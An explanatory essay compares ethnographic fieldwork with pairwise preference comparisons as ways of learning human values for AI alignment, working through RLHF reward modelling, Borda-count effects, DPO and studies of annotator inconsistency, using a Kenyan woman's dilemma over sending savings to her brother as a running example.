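# Ethnographic methods and preference surveys as ways of learning human values

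## Values, preferences and the methods compared

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Chatbot developers learn much of what they know about those values from preference surveys, standard sets of questions that people answer by choosing, rating or ranking given options. The usual format is the pairwise comparison, in which a person reads two model answers and picks the better one. Anthropologists have long studied values through ethnography, in which they spend long periods with a group to study its life from within, observing and talking with its members. The resulting written account is also called an ethnography. Some critics of current practice argue that ethnography can reveal more of what people value than any survey can.

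Suppose a woman in western Kenya asks a chatbot what to do because her brother has asked her to send him her savings. Her situation is common. Kenyans send money to relatives by text message, and *Hearthholds of mobile money in western Kenya* (Kusimba, Yang and Chawla, 2016) mapped such transfers in 12 families between 2012 and 2014. In one large family, women had more sending ties to brothers than to any other kind of relative.

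In a comparison task, an annotator (a person, usually paid, who compares or rates model outputs) would read two replies to her, one advising her to keep the money and the other to send part of it. The annotator would probably be a stranger to her, and the task would record only which reply they chose. An interviewer would record the woman's own reasons. People told Kusimba and colleagues that they sent money out of love, and she might add that this brother once paid her children's school fees. A researcher who did a year of fieldwork would also see what she does when he calls. In these families nobody can openly refuse a request, so people switch the phone off or "lose" it.

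The reasons for a choice can matter more than the choice itself. Sykes (2013), in *Mortgaging the bridewealth*, describes Rosalind, a Papua New Guinean woman in Australia who, with her husband, turns down her brother's requests for loans. (Sykes changed names and details, and presents the cases as indicative of households, not as portraits of individuals.) Rosalind's husband took out a mortgage to build her parents a house as bridewealth, the payment a husband makes to his wife's family. In her view, the house left her brother with less to do for their parents. She still feels sorry for him. A set of comparisons would not distinguish her refusal from that of a woman who wanted to save for a car.

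### Values and preferences

A value is something that a person or group considers good, right or worth caring about, and uses to judge acts and desires. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, whatever the reason. The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn made a similar distinction in 1951 when he defined a value as a conception of "the desirable". The entry on values in The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology explains that his term covers only desires that people consider justified. The woman in Kenya may want to keep her money but also think that a good sister would not want to. Her desire and her value then conflict, and her choice alone will not show which one she followed.

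In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose an option, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered. All three are "thin" concepts, which convey only that one thing is better than another. Values such as honesty or helpfulness are "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate. People form their preferences from such concepts and from reasons, so a system that has learned only the preferences has little to go on in a new case. Suppose a woman favours sending her brother money because his son needs school fees. A model that has learned only that she favours sending money will wrongly advise her to send it when her brother wants a motorbike.

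There is also a serious case for inferring what people want from what they choose. Economists have long done this, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves call the theory behind it wildly successful as a foundation for economics. A well-designed choice task can also expose things that people might not volunteer in conversation, and produce estimates that few interviews would yield. In *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?* (2016), Jakiela and Ozier ran an investment experiment in rural Kenyan villages and randomly varied whether others could observe the returns. Women chose a strategy that hid how much money they had started with, even though it lowered their expected earnings. The effect was largest among women whose relatives were attending. From these choices, the economists estimated that women expected social pressure to "tax" visible income at a rate above 4%.

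The experiment worked because the women stood to lose money, whereas an annotator loses nothing by picking a reply that tells a stranger to empty her savings account. *The Specification Trap* (2025) describes preference rankings as records of which output a person clicked in a specific context. On that description, they record little beyond the choice itself, as economic choice data does, but lack the stakes that make such data persuasive.

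### The methods

Comparisons shape chatbots mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers collect annotators' choices between pairs of answers, use them to train a reward model that gives any answer a single score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. They start from comparisons because, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a person cannot put a meaningful number on a paragraph of text but can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better. RLHF also spares developers from having to define their goal. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes, nobody can specify formally what "helpful" means, yet people can rate answers for helpfulness. All the leading laboratories use RLHF alongside other techniques. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model supplies the feedback, guided by a short list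 of written principles.

In participant observation, the classic ethnographic method, the researcher takes part in people's daily life for months or years and records what they do and say. Bernard's textbook chapter *Participant Observation* explains that a year is the traditional minimum because it can take that long to settle in, learn the language, win people's trust and be able to ask good questions. He cites a 1962 finding by Raoul Naroll that anthropologists who stayed at least a year were more likely to report on sensitive matters such as witchcraft and political feuds. Participant observers also count things and hand out questionnaires, so ethnography and surveys can't be neatly divided into words and numbers. Kusimba's team, for example, surveyed 100 people and drew network diagrams.

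Thick description is an account of an act that includes what it means to the people involved. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description gives only the outward behaviour, such as "Her phone was off on Friday." A thick version would explain that she was avoiding a request she could not decently refuse. Thick description is a way of interpreting and writing about material that the researcher has gathered by other means.

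An elicitation interview uses open questions and follow-ups to draw out a speaker's reasons, distinctions and criteria in the speaker's own words. A textbook summary from Oxford University Press describes open-ended interviews and participant observation as the basis of anthropological fieldwork. Researchers can also use interviews alone, which takes hours where fieldwork takes a year, but then they hear about conduct without seeing it.

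Anthropologists have disagreed about what to look for when they study values. Laidlaw (2017), in *Ethics / morality*, traces the older view to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, for whom morality consisted of the rules by which a society restrains individual desire. On that view, a researcher only had to record the rules and explain why people obey them. Laidlaw thinks this left out much of moral life, including people's doubts about the rules, conflicts that no rule settles, and ideals that people hold themselves to but their neighbours do not share. Around 2000, a separate field formed to study these matters, the anthropology of ethics or morality. Some of its members draw on Aristotle and the study of virtues, others on Michel Foucault's idea that people can stand back from their own conduct and work to change it. Michael Lambek and Veena Das locate ethics in ordinary action, where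 even habitual conduct embodies judgments. If they are right, switching off a phone is as much evidence about values as stating a principle. Critics worry that if ethics is present in every act, it cannot be distinguished from social life in general.

From 1949 to 1955, Kluckhohn's Harvard project studied five communities in western New Mexico (Navaho, Zuni, Spanish-American, Mormon and Texan) to compare their values. It produced sophisticated descriptions of each, but according to The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, anthropologists remember it as a failure because the team never found a way to compare one value system with another. A reward model makes comparison easy by putting everything on one scale, though that scale may not mean anything.

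### Nine kinds of information about a value

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) note in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that a pairwise comparison does not record why an annotator chose an answer or how strongly they preferred it. It also gives annotators no way to separate what they like for themselves from what they think is good for the public, or to express a wish that neither answer addresses.

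The two researchers then analysed 1,500 answers, from people in 75 countries, to an open question about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people meant claims with sources, others expert opinion, and others unpopular views. Many also distinguished what a model should do by default from what it should do on request. The answers averaged only 40 words, and two people coding the same sample for values reached a kappa of 0.49 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement). This is shallow material by an ethnographer's standards. Still, a survey captured these distinctions, which suggests that forcing people to choose between options hides more of what they value than surveying them does.

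Their list and the Kenyan case together yield a checklist of what one might want to know about a value.

| Kind of information | What it tells | The woman and her brother |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Which option a person favours | Send the money or keep it |
| Strength | How much the person cares | What she would give up in order to help him |
| Reasons | Why the person favours it | Love, a past favour, fear of gossip |
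| Meaning of terms | What the person's words cover | Whether "help" is a gift or a loan |
| Context | Where the judgment holds | For a hospital bill, perhaps not for a business |
| Conflict | Which values pull against each other | Her brother's needs against her children's |
| Conduct | What the person does | She turns off the phone, then sends half |
| Change over time | Whether the value shifts | She gives less readily after years of requests |
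| Distribution | How many people hold it, and who | Whether other women in her county would agree |

A single comparison provides the information in the first row and little else. Ethnographers are weakest on the last row, because studying 12 families cannot show how common a value is in a county, let alone a country, however well the researcher knows those families.

### An audit of alignment papers

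*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how far alignment researchers distinguish values from preferences. The team began with four heavily cited papers, including the 2017 study that demonstrated learning from human comparisons and the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four, sorted them by citation count, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two team members read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, each with two substantive answers and a "not applicable" option for unclear cases.

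| What the team found | Share of papers | Agreement between readers on the question |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no definition or description of "values" | 79% | 75.1% |
| Treated values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% |
| Used preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% |
| Used utility maximisation (choosing whatever scores highest) | 87% | 84.2% |
| Named no specific group whose values to follow | 91% | 80.1% |
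| Described values thinly / thickly | 66% / 3% | 52.8% |

The last finding bears most directly on ethnography, but it is also the shakiest. Readers agreed on thin versus thick barely more than half the time, with a kappa of 0.239. Smart and colleagues put their overall agreement at around 85%, but the fifteen rates they list average about 70%. Roughly three papers in ten received neither label, so some of the disagreement may be between "thin" and "not applicable", in which case thick accounts would still be rare. It is not possible to tell from the published figures. The definition is also part of the problem. The team counted a treatment of values as thin if it was entirely instrumental, evaluative and calculative, and a paper about optimising a score will tend to look that way whatever its authors believe about values.

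The finding that preferences stand in for values rests on firmer agreement, but it comes from a narrow sample. All four starting papers belong to the tradition of training models on human feedback, and papers that cite them will naturally talk about preferences. The 82% therefore describes that tradition better than it describes alignment research as a whole.

A missing definition is not always an oversight. The InstructGPT paper says that its procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the project's own annotators and researchers, and does not claim to capture human values more broadly. In another paper in the sample, Burns and colleagues explicitly set aside the philosophical question, arguing that developers can avoid catastrophic outcomes without first answering it.

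## How pairwise comparisons become a reward score

Annotators compare answers from a model that can already answer questions. Developers give it a prompt, such as the Kenyan woman's question about her savings, and have it write two answers. Some tasks produce many comparisons at once. The InstructGPT annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, 2025). A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

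Each pair becomes one entry in a dataset, with the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. The entry usually contains nothing about who chose or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call these missing influences "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their examples include the annotator's identity and goal, and even the day of the week.

The developers then train the reward model, typically a language model with an added final layer that outputs the score. Most use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

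P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it tries to reduce this loss:

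loss = ln(1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The reward model computes every score from the text with the same weights, so it can also score answers that no annotator has seen.

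Finally, the developers train the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result: each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(β × r), where r is the answer's score and β sets how hard the developers push towards high scores.

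### What a 60/40 split conceals

Suppose 100 annotators compare two replies to the woman. Reply A advises her to keep the money, and reply B advises her to send part of it. Sixty annotators choose A. The total loss is lowest when the formula's probability of choosing A matches the observed share of 0.6, which happens when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41.

Very different groups of annotators could produce that gap. They might all be nearly indifferent, with a slight lean towards A. They might be firmly divided over duty, with 60 who think that her children come first and 40 who think that a sister must help. Or they might agree about duty but read her word "help" differently, so that 60 imagine a gift and 40 a loan that she will get back. A good adviser could give either reply in the first case, would set out both duties in the second, and would ask what she means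 in the third, but the reward model gets the same 0.41 in all three. *The Specification Trap* notes that whim, conformity and deliberate attempts to steer the model can also leave identical data.

One choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss. With a 60/40 split, each choice carries about 0.97 bits, and if everyone predictably chooses the same answer, each choice carries almost none. Asking 10,000 annotators instead of 100 would estimate the 60% more precisely but would not show which of the three groups the developers had consulted.

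The last training step can also make the model favor a reply much more strongly than the annotators did. If the original model was equally likely to write either reply, then at β = 1 the trained model writes A 60% of the time, in line with the annotators' preferences. At β = 10 the odds of A over B rise to 1.5^10, about 58 to 1, so the model almost never writes B.

### How a second choice can come first

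Now suppose the model also writes a reply C, which tells the woman to send everything. The same 60% of annotators rank the replies A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of annotators who would choose each reply over each of the others.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the money | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B: send part | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
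| C: send everything | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

Most people prefer A to either alternative, but B has the highest average win rate. If annotators compare every pair equally often, B's Bradley-Terry score is about 0.31 higher than A's. The fitted model then predicts that 42% of people would choose A over B, when 60% do. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gets the same averages with five people ranking three colours.

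Ranking options by their average win rate is a version of a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks answers exactly as this rule does, given unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. Developers who pool comparisons from annotators with different values are therefore in effect using a voting rule to combine their preferences, even if they don't intend to.

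B's victory may be reasonable, since nobody ranks B last, whereas 40% rank A last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement, and many people would want that from a public adviser. Halpern and colleagues repeat the traditional complaint that the Borda count favours bland options over distinctive ones.

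The rule's dependence on the list of options is harder to defend. Without C, A wins 60 to 40. Adding C puts B on top, even though C is nobody's first choice. In RLHF the list is whatever the model wrote, and models tend to write many near-copies of the same answer. These can also shift the scores, so part of a score may reflect what the model tends to write. Annotators could also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

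The count also leaves out how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose 1 point from the extra reading, while the other 20% gain 10 points. Including the information benefits users by 1.2 points on average, but its score is ln(4), or about 1.39, lower than the score for leaving it out. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The learned ranking does match it when hidden influences act as the same random noise on every answer. They also point out that giving more weight to strong feelings is risky, because it rewards whoever holds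 the most extreme views.

Xiao and colleagues think RLHF works well, even though it can pass over the majority's favourite, because developers usually pay only one annotator to judge each pair. Each recorded result is then 1 or 0 rather than a fraction such as 0.6, and an answer that wins all its recorded comparisons always gets the top score. The same holds when developers collect several judgments but keep only the majority's choice, which would put A first in the example.

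However, when only one annotator judges each pair, the guarantee applies to the recorded choices, not to the population the annotators are drawn from. If a different randomly chosen person judges each pair of replies to the woman, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get the same score.

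Such circles can also arise in a whole population, even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose answer A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Each win calls for a gap of ln(2) between the scores, but the gaps around a circle must add up to zero. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, found that a reward model that distinguishes more finely between answers does not solve this. It loses less information but exposes more conflicts that no set of scores can fit. In their tests, which included real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

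Real reward models only approximate a Borda count, because one set of weights has to produce all the scores. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward model that adds up weighted features of an answer cannot reproduce the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can even rank two answers in the wrong order when every annotator agrees on which is better.

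### What richer feedback recovers

Developers can recover some of the missing information by using rating scales that capture how strongly a person prefers one answer. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and the eight-point scale without a tie that Anthropic used for early versions of its chatbot Claude. Most developers then reduce each rating to a chosen and a rejected answer before training. Even if they kept the full ratings, one person's "much better" might be another's "slightly better", and the same person's answers can change from day to day.

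Asking the same annotator a second question can help distinguish indifference from disagreement without a rating scale. If people are nearly indifferent, their first choice does little to predict their next one. If they are divided over duty, someone who favours keeping the money in one case will probably favour it in a similar case. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator are enough, under mild assumptions, to identify the types of people in the group. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

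Training separate reward models for individuals, or for groups who make similar choices, keeps the preferences of the 60 and the 40 separate. The admissions chatbot could then tell low-income students about the grant. Few annotators make enough choices to train their own model, so developers usually describe each person as a mixture of shared patterns. Someone must still decide which model to follow when everyone has to get the same answer. A chatbot that always follows the user's own model may also narrow what that user reads and reinforce their existing views.

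Siththaranjan and colleagues instead built a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. They trained it on a set of Anthropic's comparisons in which annotators had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without labeling which was which. They then tried jailbreak prompts, designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. For one version of the new model, ranking answers by the very bottom of their ranges cut this to 13.4%. That version predicted which of two answers annotators had judged more helpful with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Developers can treat a wide range as a warning that a reply is contested, but they cannot tell from it whether people disagree about duty or have misread a word.

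Developers can also collect separate scores for several attributes, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which at least reveals that two values conflict. *The Specification Trap* objects that this only postpones weighing the values against each other, since the chatbot still has to give one answer. That is true, but the weights are then visible and people can argue about them, whereas in ordinary RLHF they are implicit in the annotators' choices.

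Written reasons recover the most information. An annotator who writes "she should lend it, not give it" has supplied a reason, a condition and a reading of "help". Lambert notes that such critiques are harder to collect and that developers do not use them much. Training on them also takes the extra step of turning the text into a signal. One option is a value profile, a short description of a person's values that a model uses to predict that person's judgments. No design on this list records how people act, because annotators only judge replies to a woman they will never speak to.

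### Training without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023 to train a chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In the formula for the ideal chatbot, exp(β × r) determines how much more likely an answer becomes, so developers can calculate its score r from the change in its probability, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels. Developers can therefore put the changes in probability straight into the loss, and training makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

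Direct preference optimization (DPO) saves a stage of training but recovers none of the lost information, since the data and the loss are the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* observes that DPO replaces the explicit reward model with an implicit one and still has no theory of whose preferences count. Dong and colleagues extended their result about circular preferences to DPO.

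Nash learning from human feedback makes a bigger change by dropping single scores. It trains the chatbot so that its answers win at least half of their pairwise comparisons against any rival. Where preferences run in a circle, it can mix several answers instead of picking one arbitrarily. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, in the worst case, no other method using anonymous comparisons does substantially better for people's average benefit. But in the example, where most people prefer A to each alternative, an unrestricted version of the method would always output A, and the 40% who rank it last would never see anything else.

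### The critique of "preferentism" and the case for comparisons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think alignment goes wrong before anyone adds up votes. They call the dominant approach "preferentist" and break it into four claims. The first is that people's behaviour roughly maximises the satisfaction of their preferences. The second is that rational agents maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The other two are that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

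They argue, against the first idea, that people form preferences through a process rather than starting with them. In their model, people first evaluate each option by several standards, weigh those evaluations against each other where they can, and then decide. The woman might judge each reply by what it does for her brother and what it does for her children, then balance the two. Using a single score assumes that such a balance always exists, but people sometimes refuse to trade one value for another.

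They also doubt that learned scores will remain valid outside the setting that produced them. Annotators usually judge how well a reply follows an instruction, not whether it would be good for the user's life as a whole. Rewards attached to single moments also don't easily capture values that extend over time, such as keeping a promise. This matters less for a chatbot's reward model, which can process a whole conversation, but the conversation may not include the fact that the brother once paid the children's school fees.

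Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. They include DPO and Siththaranjan's ranges of scores in their criticism. Their proposal would change the question that annotators answer, but annotators would still have to judge whether a reply meets the standard. Asking them to compare two replies is one way to collect those judgments.

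They also concede that in narrow settings such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework, people usually know how to trade cost against quality or time against comfort, and a single score can represent those trade-offs well. They accept that scores are useful because they are compact. A complete list of someone's preferences would be enormous and would give little guidance in a new situation.

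Choosing the better of two poems takes less time and skill than writing one, which makes comparisons practical to collect. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes their continued use partly to their consistent form. Developers can pool thousands of choices from different people and fit them all with one formula, which nobody can do with thousands of interview transcripts. People can also judge helpfulness without being able to define it, so comparisons may pick up standards that an interviewer would miss.

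The resulting scores also predict choices. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model only on judgments of helpfulness, it picked the annotator's choice in 72.6% of comparisons it had not seen, where guessing would get 50%. That accuracy is useful, given that the model has no information about the person choosing. Some of the other 27.4% must come from carelessness and close calls, and some may come from people with different values, but the dataset does not distinguish between these causes. A correct prediction also does not show that the annotator chose well. The textbook warns that annotators may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong, and a reward model that predicts their choices accurately will also score such answers highly.

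## What an annotator's answer measures

A reward model learns from annotators' clicks, and what a click reveals depends on how the annotator made the choice. Someone comparing the two replies to the woman in Kenya has to work out what "better" means here, recall what they know about savings and brothers, weigh it up and choose a reply. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers assume both that the annotator has a preference and that the task captures it. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied for sixty years how both assumptions fail.

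### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published a study of people who had answered the same political questions more than once. On several issues, their earlier and later answers were so weakly correlated that many people seemed to be answering at random. Researchers use the term "non-attitude" for an answer from someone who has no view on the question. According to research that Ghafouri and colleagues review, people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and results can shift dramatically when a questionnaire offers "don't know" as an option. Well-informed people also give non-attitudes when a question is new to them.

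An annotator who has never thought about what a sister owes her brother can still choose A or B, and the dataset records that choice as a judgment about family duty. This matters less when one answer is plainly worse, because most people then do prefer the other.

### Preferences made during the task

A constructed preference is one that a person forms during the task from whatever the question makes salient. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Such preference reversals are hard to explain if people look up a ranking they already hold. People also choose differently when the same outcome is described as a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate.

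The political scientist John Zaller explained similar shifts in political opinion by suggesting that people hold many considerations at once and answer based on those that come to mind. An annotator might vote for a reply to the Kenyan woman that opened with her children's school fees, but not for the same advice if it opened with her brother's past kindness. Unlike a non-attitude, this answer reflects things the annotator cares about, but a different wording would have brought other concerns to mind.

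People can also lose track of what they chose. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 annotators picked the better of two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. Four times for each annotator, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected. The annotators missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One annotator had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

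Poor memory may explain much of this, since the texts were unfamiliar and annotators could no longer see both answers. Some annotators who hadn't reported a swap still gave explanations that fitted their original choice. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the choices were arbitrary, but it weakens the case for collecting written reasons, because annotators who explain a choice after making it may describe whatever is on the screen.

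### One word, several meanings

A question has measurement invariance if it means the same thing to the different groups who answer it. "Which reply is more helpful?" may not have it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. The first might choose a reply that explains how to protect savings, the second a reply that acknowledges the woman's guilt, and the third a reply that suggests what to tell her brother. All three might agree about what she owes him, but a reward model would treat their choices as conflicting preferences.

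If annotators hold different values, developers might train separate reward models for them, but if they read a word differently, developers need a better question. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a case from the Global AI Dialogues project. Participants in Nigeria, Japan and Germany all wanted AI in education to be accessible, but the Nigerians meant the quality of its output, and the Japanese and Germans meant personalisation.

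### Do people agree with themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets in which the same person had rated very similar items. For the first, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The system stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see.

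The second dataset contains ratings of prompts but no answers to them. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle as the example of 0. They chose mostly borderline prompts.

Ghafouri's team found similar prompts using a model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in exactly the same direction. They kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of such differences. By this test, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were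 inconsistent.

Neither figure measures instability alone. In 71 of the 136 PRISM cases, the two answers were not identical, so different scores may have been right. The paper's appendix also reports a 55% inconsistency rate among 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold. If those pairs include different models' answers to the same message, large gaps between their scores are to be expected.

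The 673 PluriHarms results come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the team judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. Its breakdown implies that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results, the annotator gave the higher score to the prompt the team also considered more harmful.

The three pairs that the team considered equivalent offer a better test. On these, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of results and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 24% of results for the reactor prompts but only 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and not everyone would agree. In one pair, about finding security flaws in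 an app, only one of the prompts ruled out exploiting them.

### The 44 exact repeats

The most direct evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same message. The gaps ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and assigned it a likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example | Scores |
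|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A non-committal answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Confusion or careless reading | 4 (9%) | An answer that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

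The sample is small, and because the team selected only inconsistent cases, it cannot show how common any of these causes is. The team also inferred the causes largely from the content, without asking participants what they had been thinking. It reasoned that a greeting gives people no basis for a preference, whereas a non-committal answer about a celebrity can seem balanced one moment and evasive the next. It therefore classified all 18 generic exchanges as non-attitudes. It classified no case involving a question of values that way, although the paper warns that non-attitudes are a particular danger for such questions.

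The scores for the greeting also have more mundane explanations. Kirk and colleagues found that scores in PRISM spike at 50 because some participants never moved the slider, so the greeting's score of 50 may not be a judgment. Participants saw answers side by side, so the same plain greeting could look poor next to a warmer one or perfect next to a broken one.

### Changing the verdict

Unstable answers matter more if they change what a model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each PluriHarms annotator's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Age, education, politics and psychological traits were poor predictors of inconsistency, so developers could not easily screen out inconsistent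 annotators in advance.

The team then simulated panels of five annotators who decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. The paper reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. That figure seems to add two separate comparisons. Using only the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%, and using only the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts.

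Even the 11% does not show that the consistent annotators were right. A theme can include both mild and serious requests, and an annotator who carefully told them apart would give widely varying scores and so look inconsistent. Many of the prompts were also borderline, so the verdicts were easy to change. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators this way would produce better reward models.

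### From scores to choices

All of these results come from rating scales, and people may answer more consistently when they compare items. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators making aesthetic judgments agreed with each other more when comparing pairs than when scoring items one at a time. Their scores differed partly because they used the scale differently, with personal averages ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5.

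Choices are not fully stable either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

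Two explanations could account for annotators giving the same answer on 68% of repeated pairs. They may have a preference on every pair but choose the answer they favour only 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). A defender of current practice could treat this as ordinary noise, since the Bradley-Terry formula allows for it and will find the favoured answer with enough data. Or they may have firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68), in which case almost two thirds of their choices would not reflect what they value. Asking a third time would not separate the two explanations, because both predict three matching answers for 52% of pairs. Asking a fourth time would separate them only slightly, since the first predicts four matching answers for 41% of pairs and the second for 44%.

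Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning, and that developers could build richer models of noise, for example by estimating how reliable each annotator is. But they argue that developers should treat the causes of inconsistency differently, discarding or giving less weight to a non-attitude but improving the question when a preference is constructed. They add that the inconsistency in PluriHarms was not random, because it was associated with more lenient judgments of harm.

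The first reply is stronger than the second, given the doubts about how inconsistency was measured. Still, random guessing does limited damage. If 36% of annotators have a view and split 90 to 10, while everyone else guesses, the total is about 64 to 36, and the same answer still wins. A cue that pushes many people the same way, such as alarming wording, is more dangerous because collecting more answers only measures its effect more precisely.

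Random errors can also make a reward model rely more on superficial features. When Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of the training data, the reward model's scores followed answer length more closely. Developers could easily overlook this, because swapping 10% of the pairs lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

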